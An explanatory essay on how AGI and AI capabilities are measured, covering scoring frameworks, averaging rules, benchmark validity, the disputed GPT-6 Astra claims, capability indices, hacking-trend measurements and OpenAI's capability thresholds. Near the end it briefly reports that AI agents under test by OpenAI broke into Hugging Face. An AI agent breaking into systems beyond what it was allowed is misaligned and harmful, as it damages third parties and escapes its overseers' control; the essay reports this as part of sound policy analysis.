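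The profile does not by itself create levels, and Burnell and colleagues do not say which profile would make a system AGI, but they identify some patterns that could serve as cutoffs. A system below the human median in even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks, while a system above the median in all ten matches at least half of the sample in each. Both patterns keep the ten results separate, so there is no need to decide how to average them into a single AGI score. The profile also leaves out what a system tends to do, such as whether it takes risks, which Burnell and colleagues consider important for safety and think requires separate tests.

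Several faculties lacked good tests when the framework appeared. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and thought existing benchmarks insufficient partly because many were public. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of those four abilities and of executive functions. As in 2023, the scheme for ranking systems came before the tests it needed, but this time its designers had specified which abilities to test and whom to compare the systems with.

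Burnell and colleagues offer their list as a hypothesis about what a system needs to be both highly capable and highly general, not as the definitive account of intelligence. They expect to revise it, since AI systems may have useful abilities that people lack. They also acknowledge that researchers have not yet established how weakness in each faculty affects practical work. Unlike a stipulated definition, the list can be wrong about what a system needs. If a system outperformed most of the sample in all ten faculties and still failed at ordinary office work, its testers would have reason to think that the list or the tests had missed something.

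## Why one system gets different scores and verdicts

Burnell and colleagues give a system ten results and no total. Hendrycks and colleagues also test ten abilities, but they add the results up into a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. In October 2025 they gave OpenAI's GPT-4 27% and its GPT-5 57%. Newer models have overtaken both, but the web page for the scores still listed only these two in August 2026. The scores are a poor guide to today's AI, but they are still a good worked example because the paper gives every part of each score, so anyone can combine the parts differently.

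### Ten scores and a total

Hendrycks and colleagues give each ability 10 points, divided among narrower abilities. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 for reasoning. It got full marks for deduction, for planning and for working out what other people know, half marks for finding the rule behind a pattern, and none for adaptation. Psychologists test adaptation by having someone sort cards by an unstated rule while the examiner says only whether each choice is right.

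| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The tests of long-term memory storage check whether a system can use tomorrow what it is told today, such as an address or the ending of a draft novel. Neither model had any appreciable ability to do this. Hendrycks and colleagues considered this deficit perhaps the most important obstacle to AGI, because a system that cannot store new memories has to relearn the background to its work in every conversation.

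The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues specifies tasks and gives sample questions but does not set a fixed exam. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to raise the score by training a model on the published questions, and they advise graders to rephrase questions for the same reason. However, two honest graders may disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to issue their own estimates, and an earlier version of their own paper gave GPT-5 a score of 58%.

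The total also depends on the weights. If long-term memory storage counted for 30% of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44%. If it counted for nothing, GPT-5 would score 63%. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally but accept that unequal weights could be reasonable.

Test designers sometimes set weights without meaning to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, which has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A simple average over all the questions counts law almost six times as much as chemistry, although nobody has argued that knowledge of law is that much better than knowledge of chemistry as evidence of general intelligence.

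### Averaging the same scores differently

Adding the scores and dividing by ten gives the arithmetic mean, under which a point gained in mathematics makes up for a point lost in memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system could then look general while failing completely at something essential. He uses a family of averages called generalized means, which differ in how far they let strengths offset weaknesses:

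> M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

- s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and n is the number of them.
- p sets how far a high score can make up for a low one. The lower p is, the less it can.

When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. When p is 0, the formula would divide by zero, so it is replaced by the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. When p is −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

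A system that scores 90 on one test and 10 on another has an arithmetic mean of 50, a geometric mean of 30 and a harmonic mean of 18. For a system that scores 50 on both tests, all three means are 50.

GPT-5's ten scores, as percentages, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their arithmetic mean is 57, but their geometric mean is 0 because one score is 0. A system that scored 100 in nine abilities and 0 in the tenth would also have a geometric mean of 0, as would one that scored 0 in all ten.

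Fourati avoids this by replacing any zero with a very small number, one millionth of full marks. With that floor, the geometric mean of GPT-5's scores is about 15%. (He reports 16%, because he used the scores from the earlier version of the paper.) But the size of the floor makes a large difference to the result:

| Rule applied to GPT-5's ten scores | Result |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57% |
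| Geometric mean, zero replaced by a hundredth of full marks | 39% |
| Geometric mean, zero replaced by a thousandth | 31% |
| Geometric mean, zero replaced by a millionth | 15% |
| Geometric mean, zero left as it is | 0% |

A hundred-question memory test could not distinguish a system that remembers one thing in a thousand from one that remembers one in a million, so the choice between 31% and 15% rests on a difference the examiner cannot observe.

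Fourati's preferred measure averages the generalized mean over every p from −1 to 1. For GPT-5, the mean falls from 58% when p is 1 to 50% when p is 0.5 and 16% when p is 0, and is close to zero for most values below that. The overall average is 24%, compared with 7% for GPT-4. He chose the range because values of p below −1 give almost every uneven system a score near zero, while values above 1 hide failures. This is a sensible compromise, but averaging from 0 to 1, with the same scores and floor, would give GPT-5 about 46%.

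He finds some outside support for the lower figure, 24%, in GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of Chollet's puzzles. Two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%, closer to 24% than to the arithmetic mean of 58%. This is weak evidence, because the percentage of puzzles a system solves depends on how hard they are, and an easier set might have produced a score near 58%.

The averaging rule also affects how fast a system seems to improve. If OpenAI had raised GPT-5's score for storing memories from 0 to 3 points out of 10 and changed nothing else, its arithmetic mean would have risen from 57% to 60%, and its strict geometric mean from 0% to 54%. An agency with a 50% threshold would have found GPT-5 above it both before and after the change if it used the arithmetic mean, but only after the change if it used the geometric mean.

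### Whether strengths should offset weaknesses

Fourati's main argument is that mental abilities depend on one another. For example, people use working memory when they reason, so someone with very poor working memory will also reason badly. Similarly, a machine's weakest part often limits what the whole machine can do. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They compare a mind to an engine and warn that their own total score could mislead, because a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia if it couldn't store memories. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

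The case for letting strengths compensate for weaknesses is that people and machines find ways around their weaknesses. A forgetful manager who keeps a good diary may do her job well. Developers likewise let a model reread a long record of earlier work, or search a database for facts it would otherwise get wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say they create a brittle illusion of generality. In their view, rereading takes a lot of computation and fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated background. An employer could test this by giving the system a two-week task, without having to define memory.

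A strict geometric mean would also give an overall score of zero to someone deaf from birth, because she would get no points for auditory processing, one of the ten abilities scored. Few people would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. Such a rule makes sense only if every ability on the list is essential. Fourati's argument supports treating memory as essential, but gives much less support for hearing.

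Dividing the abilities more finely makes the problem worse. When Fourati took geometric means within each ability, GPT-5's reasoning score fell from 70% to 19% or 5%, depending on the weights, because it scored zero for adaptation. Its auditory processing score fell from 60% to nearly zero because, despite full marks for recognising speech, it had no points for rhythm, musical judgement or telling the sounds in words apart. Under this kind of rule, an examiner can lower a system's score by splitting one ability into several, because a finer list is more likely to contain a zero.

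Fourati accepts that no single number can capture general intelligence, and he wants developers to report both kinds of average. People making decisions often need neither. A hospital that needs a system to follow patients for months should reject one that cannot store memories, however good its other scores are. An agency worried about hacking should look at the scores relevant to hacking, because being unable to keep a beat does not make a system less dangerous.

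### When a test made for people is given to a machine

Every averaging rule assumes that the ten scores measure what their names suggest. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) sets out several kinds of evidence that a language model benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, a property called construct validity. For example, a mathematical reasoning test made up of word problems has face validity if it looks like a test of mathematical reasoning, and content validity if its questions cover all the important parts of the subject. It has predictive validity if people who score well go on to do well at work that requires such reasoning. Its scores should also agree more closely with those of other mathematical reasoning tests than with those of tests of something else. If its scores correlated more strongly with reading ability than with other mathematics scores, it would mainly be a reading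 test.

Many benchmarks lack evidence of validity. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks to support an old complaint that computer scientists mostly fail to define what they want to measure or to show that they have measured it. The paper concludes that many benchmarks are largely useless. This goes too far, because a benchmark without evidence of validity may still be valid, and a model that suddenly solves problems its predecessors could not has clearly changed in some way. But without that evidence, it is hard to say how the model has changed.

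Chollet's early puzzles show patterns of coloured squares, and a system has to work out the rule that produces them. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo says that older language models could solve similar puzzles quite accurately if someone described the squares in words. The puzzles were supposed to test reasoning, but the models' low scores on the pictures may have been partly due to poor vision.

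Scores on psychological tests developed for people are also hard to interpret when a language model takes the test. Sühr and colleagues compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot's arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean the robot had died. Psychologists choose their questions, and decide what the scores mean, by studying how people answer. They have to repeat that work before they can interpret the answers of something very different.

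Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 full marks for writing clear and organised prose, but none for a basic exercise in recognising letters, such as saying which letter is missing from "do_r". A child who could not do this would probably be unable to write a paragraph. GPT-4 could write paragraphs and still fail because a language model processes text in chunks rather than letter by letter. Its score on the exercise therefore reflects its input format, and is not the evidence about reading ability that a child's score would be.

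Psychologists have a formal way of checking for this. They often model a person's score on one question as:

> X = α + λ × ξ + ε

- X is the score on the question.
- ξ (xi) is the ability that the test is meant to measure, which nobody can observe directly.
- λ (lambda) is how strongly that ability affects the answer.
- α (alpha) is the score to expect when ξ is zero, so it is higher for easier questions.
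- ε (epsilon) is everything else, including luck.

A test has measurement invariance if people with the same ability are equally likely to get each score, whatever group they belong to. If French and German speakers with equal mathematical ability do differently on a question, the translation may be the cause. For the missing letter, α seems to be much lower for GPT-4 than for people who write equally well. Researchers can estimate numbers such as α separately for people and for language models. If the numbers differ, the same total score does not mean the same thing for both.

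A human-like score is poor evidence that a machine shares a human trait, as Sühr and colleagues show with personality tests. These tests ask people to rate statements from 1 to 5, including opposites such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". A program that answers 4 to everything gets 4 for the first statement but 2 for the second, because the examiner reverses the scale for that one, and its average is 3. Human averages on one such test lie between 2.89 and 3.66, so a program that ignores the statements can look like a fairly typical person.

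Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and should develop new tests for it. They do not claim to have shown that language models lack intelligence or personality, and they grant that comparing models with people can be informative. Olawale Salaudeen co-wrote both their paper and Hendrycks and colleagues', so the two positions may be less opposed than they appear. A rule does not always need measurement invariance. If a law applies to any system that can transcribe speech as accurately as a trained typist, an inspector only has to compare the transcripts. But if officials want to infer from a score on ten abilities that a system could do work nobody has tested it on, they are relying on a connection that researchers have so far established only for people.

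Burnell and colleagues argue that earlier measures of AGI cover too little of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people's performance. They propose giving the same tasks to a large sample of adults. This would improve the comparison, but it would not show that a task draws on the same ability in a machine as in a person.

### Verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

Disagreements of this kind became very public in September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era". Asked about AGI, he said he personally thought "we're there". Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, observes in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

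Both had an interest in the answer. TNW (2026) reports that Huang's post also mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips on which OpenAI had trained Astra. He was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre, who had called its location "the birthplace of AGI". This was the second time that year Huang had announced the arrival of AGI, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The first time, he cited the popularity of AI agents, which reflects customer demand more than what any system can do.

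AGI Society compared Astra's published results with a long list of tests researchers have proposed for general intelligence. The list includes Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a system must create something its designers cannot explain by how they designed it. It also includes computer scientist Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which machines must do the jobs people are paid to do, and a coffee test attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, AGI Society used evidence from earlier GPT models because nobody had published results for Astra. It concludes that there is no generally accepted test of AGI.

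The many other results OpenAI had reported were uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a system operates a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Each percentage depends on how hard the tasks were, so Astra was not necessarily more than twice as good at mathematics as at automation. But given these scores, someone who cared mainly about mathematics might reach a different verdict from someone who wanted to automate an office.

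AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with the abilities of another. Within days of the claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. An internal model more capable than Astra had produced the solution, and Astra had helped to formalise and check it. If mathematicians confirm the proof, it will be evidence of what OpenAI can build, but not evidence that Astra could have found the proof itself.

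Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, replied to Huang within hours. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus did not score Astra under the definition he had helped write. Instead, he referred to ten varied tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed earlier, of which a system would have to complete at least eight. Forrester objected that several of the tasks require something closer to superintelligence, and concluded that AGI had arrived but was barely competent.

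Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who first took up the term AGI, had been using Astra. He told Musser that it worked faster than he could but did nothing he could not have done himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Speed counts to some extent under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, and an employer would value it. Goertzel thinks generality requires something else, so he and Brockman could watch Astra do the same work and still disagree about what to call the system.

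### One model and two test set-ups

The most widely quoted number in the dispute came from ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's benchmark. A system explores unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, rather than completing still pictures, and has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software that presents the tasks to a model and passes its actions back) and 99.9% with another.

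The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can carry forward. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness keeps notes the model chooses to write, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work.

The harness affected the score more than the model's reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness with maximum effort. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

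News reports often compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. This is misleading because Sol was tested in the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement. TNW admits that it published the misleading comparison.

OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before Astra's release. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with a harness that retained its reasoning and condensed long conversations. OpenAI had an interest in higher scores, but its complaint was reasonable if customers normally use the model with both settings on.

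Both scores are correct, but they serve different purposes. Comparing models from several companies requires a common set-up, because otherwise a better score may come from better supporting software. The score from the best set-up available to a customer or a criminal is more useful for judging what they could do with Astra. If a law applied to systems that score above 80% on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would be covered under one harness and exempt under the other, so the drafters would have to name the harness.

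Even a score of 99.9% would not have settled whether Astra was AGI. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, which is impressive evidence that it learns efficiently within a game. But counting actions leaves out the enormous amount of text and computing used to train the model, and Bach's objection to calling today's systems AGI was about that training. ARC Prize itself said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", according to Information Age. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told the magazine that the benchmark measures one part of intelligence, and that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test.

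### Forecasts of differently worded milestones

The same choices affect predictions. Metaculus, a website where people make forecasts, has two well-known questions about when AGI will arrive. One is about the first "weakly general" system, which has to pass a typed Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and on a test of what pronouns refer to, and learn an old video game. The other is about the first "general" system, which has to pass a harder Turing test and, among other things, assemble a model car from its instructions. Forecasters expect the general system several years later than the weakly general one.

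Part of that gap comes from a prediction about robots. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave physical skills out of their definition, so a system could score 100% under it and still be unable to build the car. In October 2025 they thought such a score was unlikely within a year because of unsolved problems such as storing new memories and avoiding invented facts.

They also list several other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. "Pandemic AI" could design and produce a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. "Recursive AI" could do all AI research without human help, and "replacement AI" could do almost every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. A labour ministry that relies on an AGI forecast may therefore prepare too early for replacement AI, and a health agency that uses the same forecast may prepare too late for pandemic AI.

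## Whether AI capabilities rise together

A health agency could safely use an AGI forecast to prepare for AI that could help cause a pandemic if AI systems gained all their abilities at about the same time. If a single general factor explained most of the differences between systems' scores, a legislature could choose one index and impose duties on systems that scored above a threshold. It would not have to agree on what the index measured, because a system with a high score would probably have the dangerous abilities too. But if abilities develop at different rates, a system might become dangerous at hacking while its general score was still below the threshold, so hacking would need its own threshold.

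### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis is the statistical method behind Spearman's *g*. It looks for a few hidden dimensions that could account for the scores on many tests, and it starts from correlations. Two tests have a correlation of 1 if their scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 if a high score on one goes with neither a high nor a low score on the other. The scores in this table are invented:

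| Model | Algebra | Logic | Reading | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 50 | 70 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 40 | 45 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 60 | 45 |
| E | 70 | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| **Loading on the general factor** | **0.96** | **0.84** | **0.84** | **0** |

Algebra correlates at 0.8 with both logic and reading, which correlate at 0.7 with each other. Hacking has a correlation of 0 with all three, largely because model A is poor at algebra but as good at hacking as model E.

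A test's loading is its correlation with the hidden factor. The analyst looks for loadings such that multiplying any two tests' loadings gives the correlation between those tests. Here the loadings are 0.96 for algebra, 0.84 for logic and reading, and zero for hacking. Multiplying algebra's loading by that of logic or reading gives about 0.8, and multiplying those of logic and reading gives about 0.7. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variation that the factor explains, which is just over 90% for algebra, 70% for logic and reading, and nothing for hacking. On average, the factor explains about 58% of the variation in the four tests. A general score would be useless for judging hacking, though an official who saw only that average might think it was a fair guide to all four tests.

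The result also depends on which models are in the sample. Without model A, which specialises in hacking, the correlation between algebra and hacking rises from 0 to 0.63. If nobody had built that model, the two abilities would have seemed to rise together.

### Early studies of language models

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied the method to 29 language models and 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but three factors described the scores better than one. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Together, the three factors explained 82% of the variation.

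Larger models tended to do better on all three factors. But models tuned to follow instructions tended to reason better and predict text worse, so a change that improves one ability may harm another. The study is small, and its statistical model fitted the data rather poorly, as its authors expected with so few AI models. A second method, better suited to small samples, gave broadly the same groups.

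Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample. For the later version of their paper, they collected scores from March 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. They began with 3,862 models and removed near-copies, partly by comparing names, which left 591. On 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, they found a general factor and a smaller one that combined knowledge with reading and writing. The 591 models were probably less varied than 591 separately developed models would be, since two with quite different names may be adaptations of the same original.

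These findings conflict less than they seem to. The three factors in the smaller study were moderately correlated, except that the correlation between reasoning and language modelling was weak and uncertain. Correlated factors can coexist with a general factor above them, as in the CHC model of human abilities. The *ADELE technical blog*, by researchers who work on AI testing, attributes the conflict partly to tests that cover too few of the relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to assemble a broad enough set of tests for people.

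A general factor would not show that the models are intelligent. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the scores reflect intelligence or "achievement", meaning expertise acquired in training, so they used the term "artificial general ability". Gignac and a colleague had earlier proposed defining AGI as the pattern of positive correlations itself, at any level of ability. Under that definition, a licence that excluded AGI might exclude some weak models.

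### One large dimension and a small one

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined newer models and harder tests. It used principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then another that captures the most of what remains.

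The first component captured about half the variation. It gave every benchmark a positive weight, whether in science, programming or mathematics, so Epoch AI called it general capability. The second component was only borderline significant when compared with random data. Models scored highly on it if they were good at using computers to carry out long tasks but relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five highest scorers were all Claude models, made by Anthropic.

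Few models had been tested on every benchmark, so Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the scores of five similar models. This may make models look more alike than they are. Still, the second component matches what Anthropic seems to have been aiming for, and it has persisted. In May 2026, Epoch AI's Alexander Barry reported that Claude models did better at software engineering, and worse at mathematics, than their general scores would predict.

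### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI also combines 41 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score a model should get on a benchmark:

> expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

- C is the model's capability, which is its ECI.
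- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- α (alpha) is the benchmark's slope, which determines how fast scores rise as capability increases.
- e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718.

The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI knows only the scores, so it uses a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all of them. Models don't all have to be run on the same benchmarks, as long as enough of the benchmarks overlap. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

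The formula in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives each model a single capability number, similar to a chess player's rating. The paper presents this as an assumption, so the existence of the index is not evidence that a single ability exists. The close match between the index's predictions and most of the actual scores is better evidence. But a model with unusual strengths still gets only one number, and Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field.

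### Why the scores rise together

AI models' scores on different abilities could rise together even if the abilities were unrelated, because developers keep adding data and computing power and work on many abilities at once. Similarly, among children aged four to fourteen, those with bigger feet tend to know more words, because both feet and vocabularies grow with age.

Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The figure was similar whether the two benchmarks came from the same field or different ones. But some benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Benchmarks may well disagree more when they cover only recent models.

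In its piece on Claudiness, Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, and developers can only raise or fail to raise it. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, but developers do all of it because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

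There is some evidence that a deeper ability underlies many AI capabilities. Early large language models learned only to predict text from the web, yet they outperformed programs that specialists had built for particular language tasks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that a model's size accounted for only 25% of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor. A deeper ability might explain some of the remaining variation, but so might better training data.

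However, developers now spend heavily on specialised training material for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if every ability improved without it. Epoch AI considers this better evidence for the contingent world than Claudiness is, but not conclusive, since specialised training might also improve other abilities. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual and checking whether the results follow general capability, but outsiders can't tell what would be unusual because they don't know what the models saw in training.

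The best reply to the objection is that a regulator may not need to know the cause. A primary school could use shoe sizes to guess roughly which pupils have the largest vocabularies, because both increase with age. Likewise, a regulator can use a general score to decide which models to test first, but only while developers keep improving everything at once. Someone who trained a model for hacking and neglected everything else would produce something like model A, and criminals have more reason than most to do that.

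### Rating the tasks instead of comparing the models

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou and colleagues rate what each question demands, rather than inferring abilities from how scores vary between models, as factor analysis does.

They wrote 18 rubrics covering several kinds of knowledge and abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other minds. According to *Scales++* (2025), a later paper that uses the rubrics, a language model rates each question from 0 to 5 on each rubric's scale. A question about the speed of a chemical reaction might get 4 for knowledge of natural science, 3 for quantitative reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds. Researchers can then see how high the ratings on each scale can go before the model being tested starts to fail, and use the resulting profile to predict whether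 it will manage a new task.

A profile of a model's abilities is closer to what a safety agency needs than a general score, because the agency can rate the steps of a dangerous task on the same scales and compare them with the profile. But the scales don't establish how many abilities a model really has, because they measure only abilities chosen in advance. These abilities are also broad, so an agency that used the scales to judge hacking would have to assume that they cover everything hacking requires.

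### Hacking in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured models' hacking ability directly. Its testers give models self-contained tasks that involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, and estimate how long each task would take a human expert. They then work out the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

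In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded both trends.

Epoch AI found that the best score on the general index had risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024. A line at that slope from o1-mini, which scored 136.6 that month, reaches about 159 by late April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7, close to the general trend, although it was well ahead of the trend in hacking.

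The two had previously risen at roughly similar rates. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of five points meant that the length of software task models could complete had roughly doubled, as measured by METR, a research non-profit. At 14 points a year, that length would double about every 4.3 months, close to AISI's 4.7 months for hacking. Someone who looked at these figures in February 2026 could reasonably have concluded that one index was enough to track both.

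Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test could not measure the limit of the model's ability. AISI also doesn't know whether the two models' results reflect a single jump or the start of a faster trend. The general index contains almost no hacking benchmarks, so a jump confined to hacking would barely have moved it.

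Epoch AI therefore built a separate index for hacking. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the index's scaling makes it unsuitable for comparing long-term progress in different fields, but that the index can reveal a sudden jump. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners received in April was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. These results support AISI's finding, but not independently, because the index includes AISI's own tests among many others.

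Even hacking may be too broad to treat as one capability. An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then develop an exploit, a way of using the flaw to do something unauthorised. Mythos Preview was clearly much better than earlier models at developing exploits, but Epoch AI was less sure that it was much better at finding flaws. In May 2026, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million of free use for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, used Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

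### What a general score can tell a regulator

A high general score is a good reason to test a model for dangerous abilities, but it is weaker evidence that the model has any particular one. An agency that relied on the score would need a wide margin. Suppose models that follow the trend become dangerous at hacking when their ECI reaches 165. Seven months of progress is worth about eight points, so a model seven months ahead of the trend in hacking would be equally dangerous at about 157. A model 13 months ahead, the top of the interval for Mythos Preview, would be equally dangerous at about 150. To catch such a model, an agency would have to test every model that scores at least as high as GPT-5, and a later model might be even further ahead of the trend.

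Even this calculation assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, argues that the spacing between scores comes from the statistical model's assumptions, as it does with IQ. Epoch AI also recalculates the whole index when it adds data, so a model's score may shift even if nobody has changed or retested the model. A rule that used the index would have to specify a dated edition and what happens when a threshold falls within a model's margin of error, which for GPT-5.5 runs from 156.4 to 161.5.

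A low general score is much less informative, because a specialised model could score low and still have one dangerous ability. An agency could catch some of these models by also requiring tests of any model that its developer had trained heavily in a dangerous field. For hacking, it could skip the general score and use hacking tests, as some AI companies do when they set thresholds for that ability alone. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Barry wrote afterwards that expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had already led Epoch AI to expect that leading models could carry out such an attack.

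## Thresholds set for one capability at a time

A company that sets a threshold that covers only hacking starts from a disaster it wants to prevent, then works back to the ability that would make the disaster possible. Anthropic calls the result an if-then commitment, meaning that if a model has a certain ability, the company must introduce stricter safeguards. Such a commitment does not mention intelligence, but someone still has to describe the ability precisely enough to recognise it.

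### From a route to harm to a safeguard

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy covering its most dangerous models, OpenAI first describes a route to severe harm, which it calls a threat model. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For hacking, one such route is a single person using a model to break into military or industrial systems.

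OpenAI tracks an ability closely only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. Someone must be able to explain how AI would lead to the harm, tests must be able to measure the ability, and the harm must be severe. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that people could not cause it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI thinks three kinds of ability qualify: biological and chemical, hacking, and AI self-improvement.

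The next step is to choose tests. Each automated test has a preset score that indicates a model may have reached the threshold. Testers check those results with slower "deep dives," such as having experts probe the model or running a laboratory study. To get as much out of the model as a determined attacker could, they use its strongest settings and a version that almost never refuses.

OpenAI sets two thresholds for each capability. A model at the High level would significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level would create an unprecedented kind of danger, and it needs safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence about a model's level, not just test scores, and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees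 them.

### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

A model is Critical in hacking if it can find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them, all without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

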